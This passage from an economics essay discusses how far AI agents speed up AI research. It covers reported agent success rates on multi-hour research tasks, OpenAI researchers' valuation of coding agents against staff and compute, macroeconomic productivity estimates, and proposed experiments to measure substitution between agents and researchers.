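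The limits in these results may not be fixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Help Net Security reports that agents rarely did high-level planning.

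OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as good as a full team without them, the agents are equivalent to about two thirds more researchers. The same gain across all research would eventually raise productivity by about 19 percent if γ is one third. But the estimate is based on the opinions of people at a company that sells the agents, in a field where most of the work happens on computers.

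Asked separately, the researchers said they would have given up 30 percent of their computing power to keep the agents. They clearly value computing power too, and OpenAI expects it to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Extra AI researchers compete for the same chips that run their experiments.

So far, the effect on the wider economy looks closer to Cowen's guess than to the 25 percent example. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* combined the time people spend using generative AI with estimates of how much faster it makes them. It calculated a gain of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points in productivity growth over a year, and called that almost certainly too generous. This figure measures people doing their existing jobs faster. New ideas from AI research would take longer to appear, so it can't show who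 is right about the next twenty years.

Researchers could get better evidence on the main unknown. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that nobody knows how much a million AI researchers would speed up AI progress, and that experiments are the best way to find out. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one, which would let economists track the human share over time. A company could give some teams more AI agents and others more chips, then compare their results to measure directly how well one input replaces the other. Nobody could run such an experiment on the growth of research in Korea or China.
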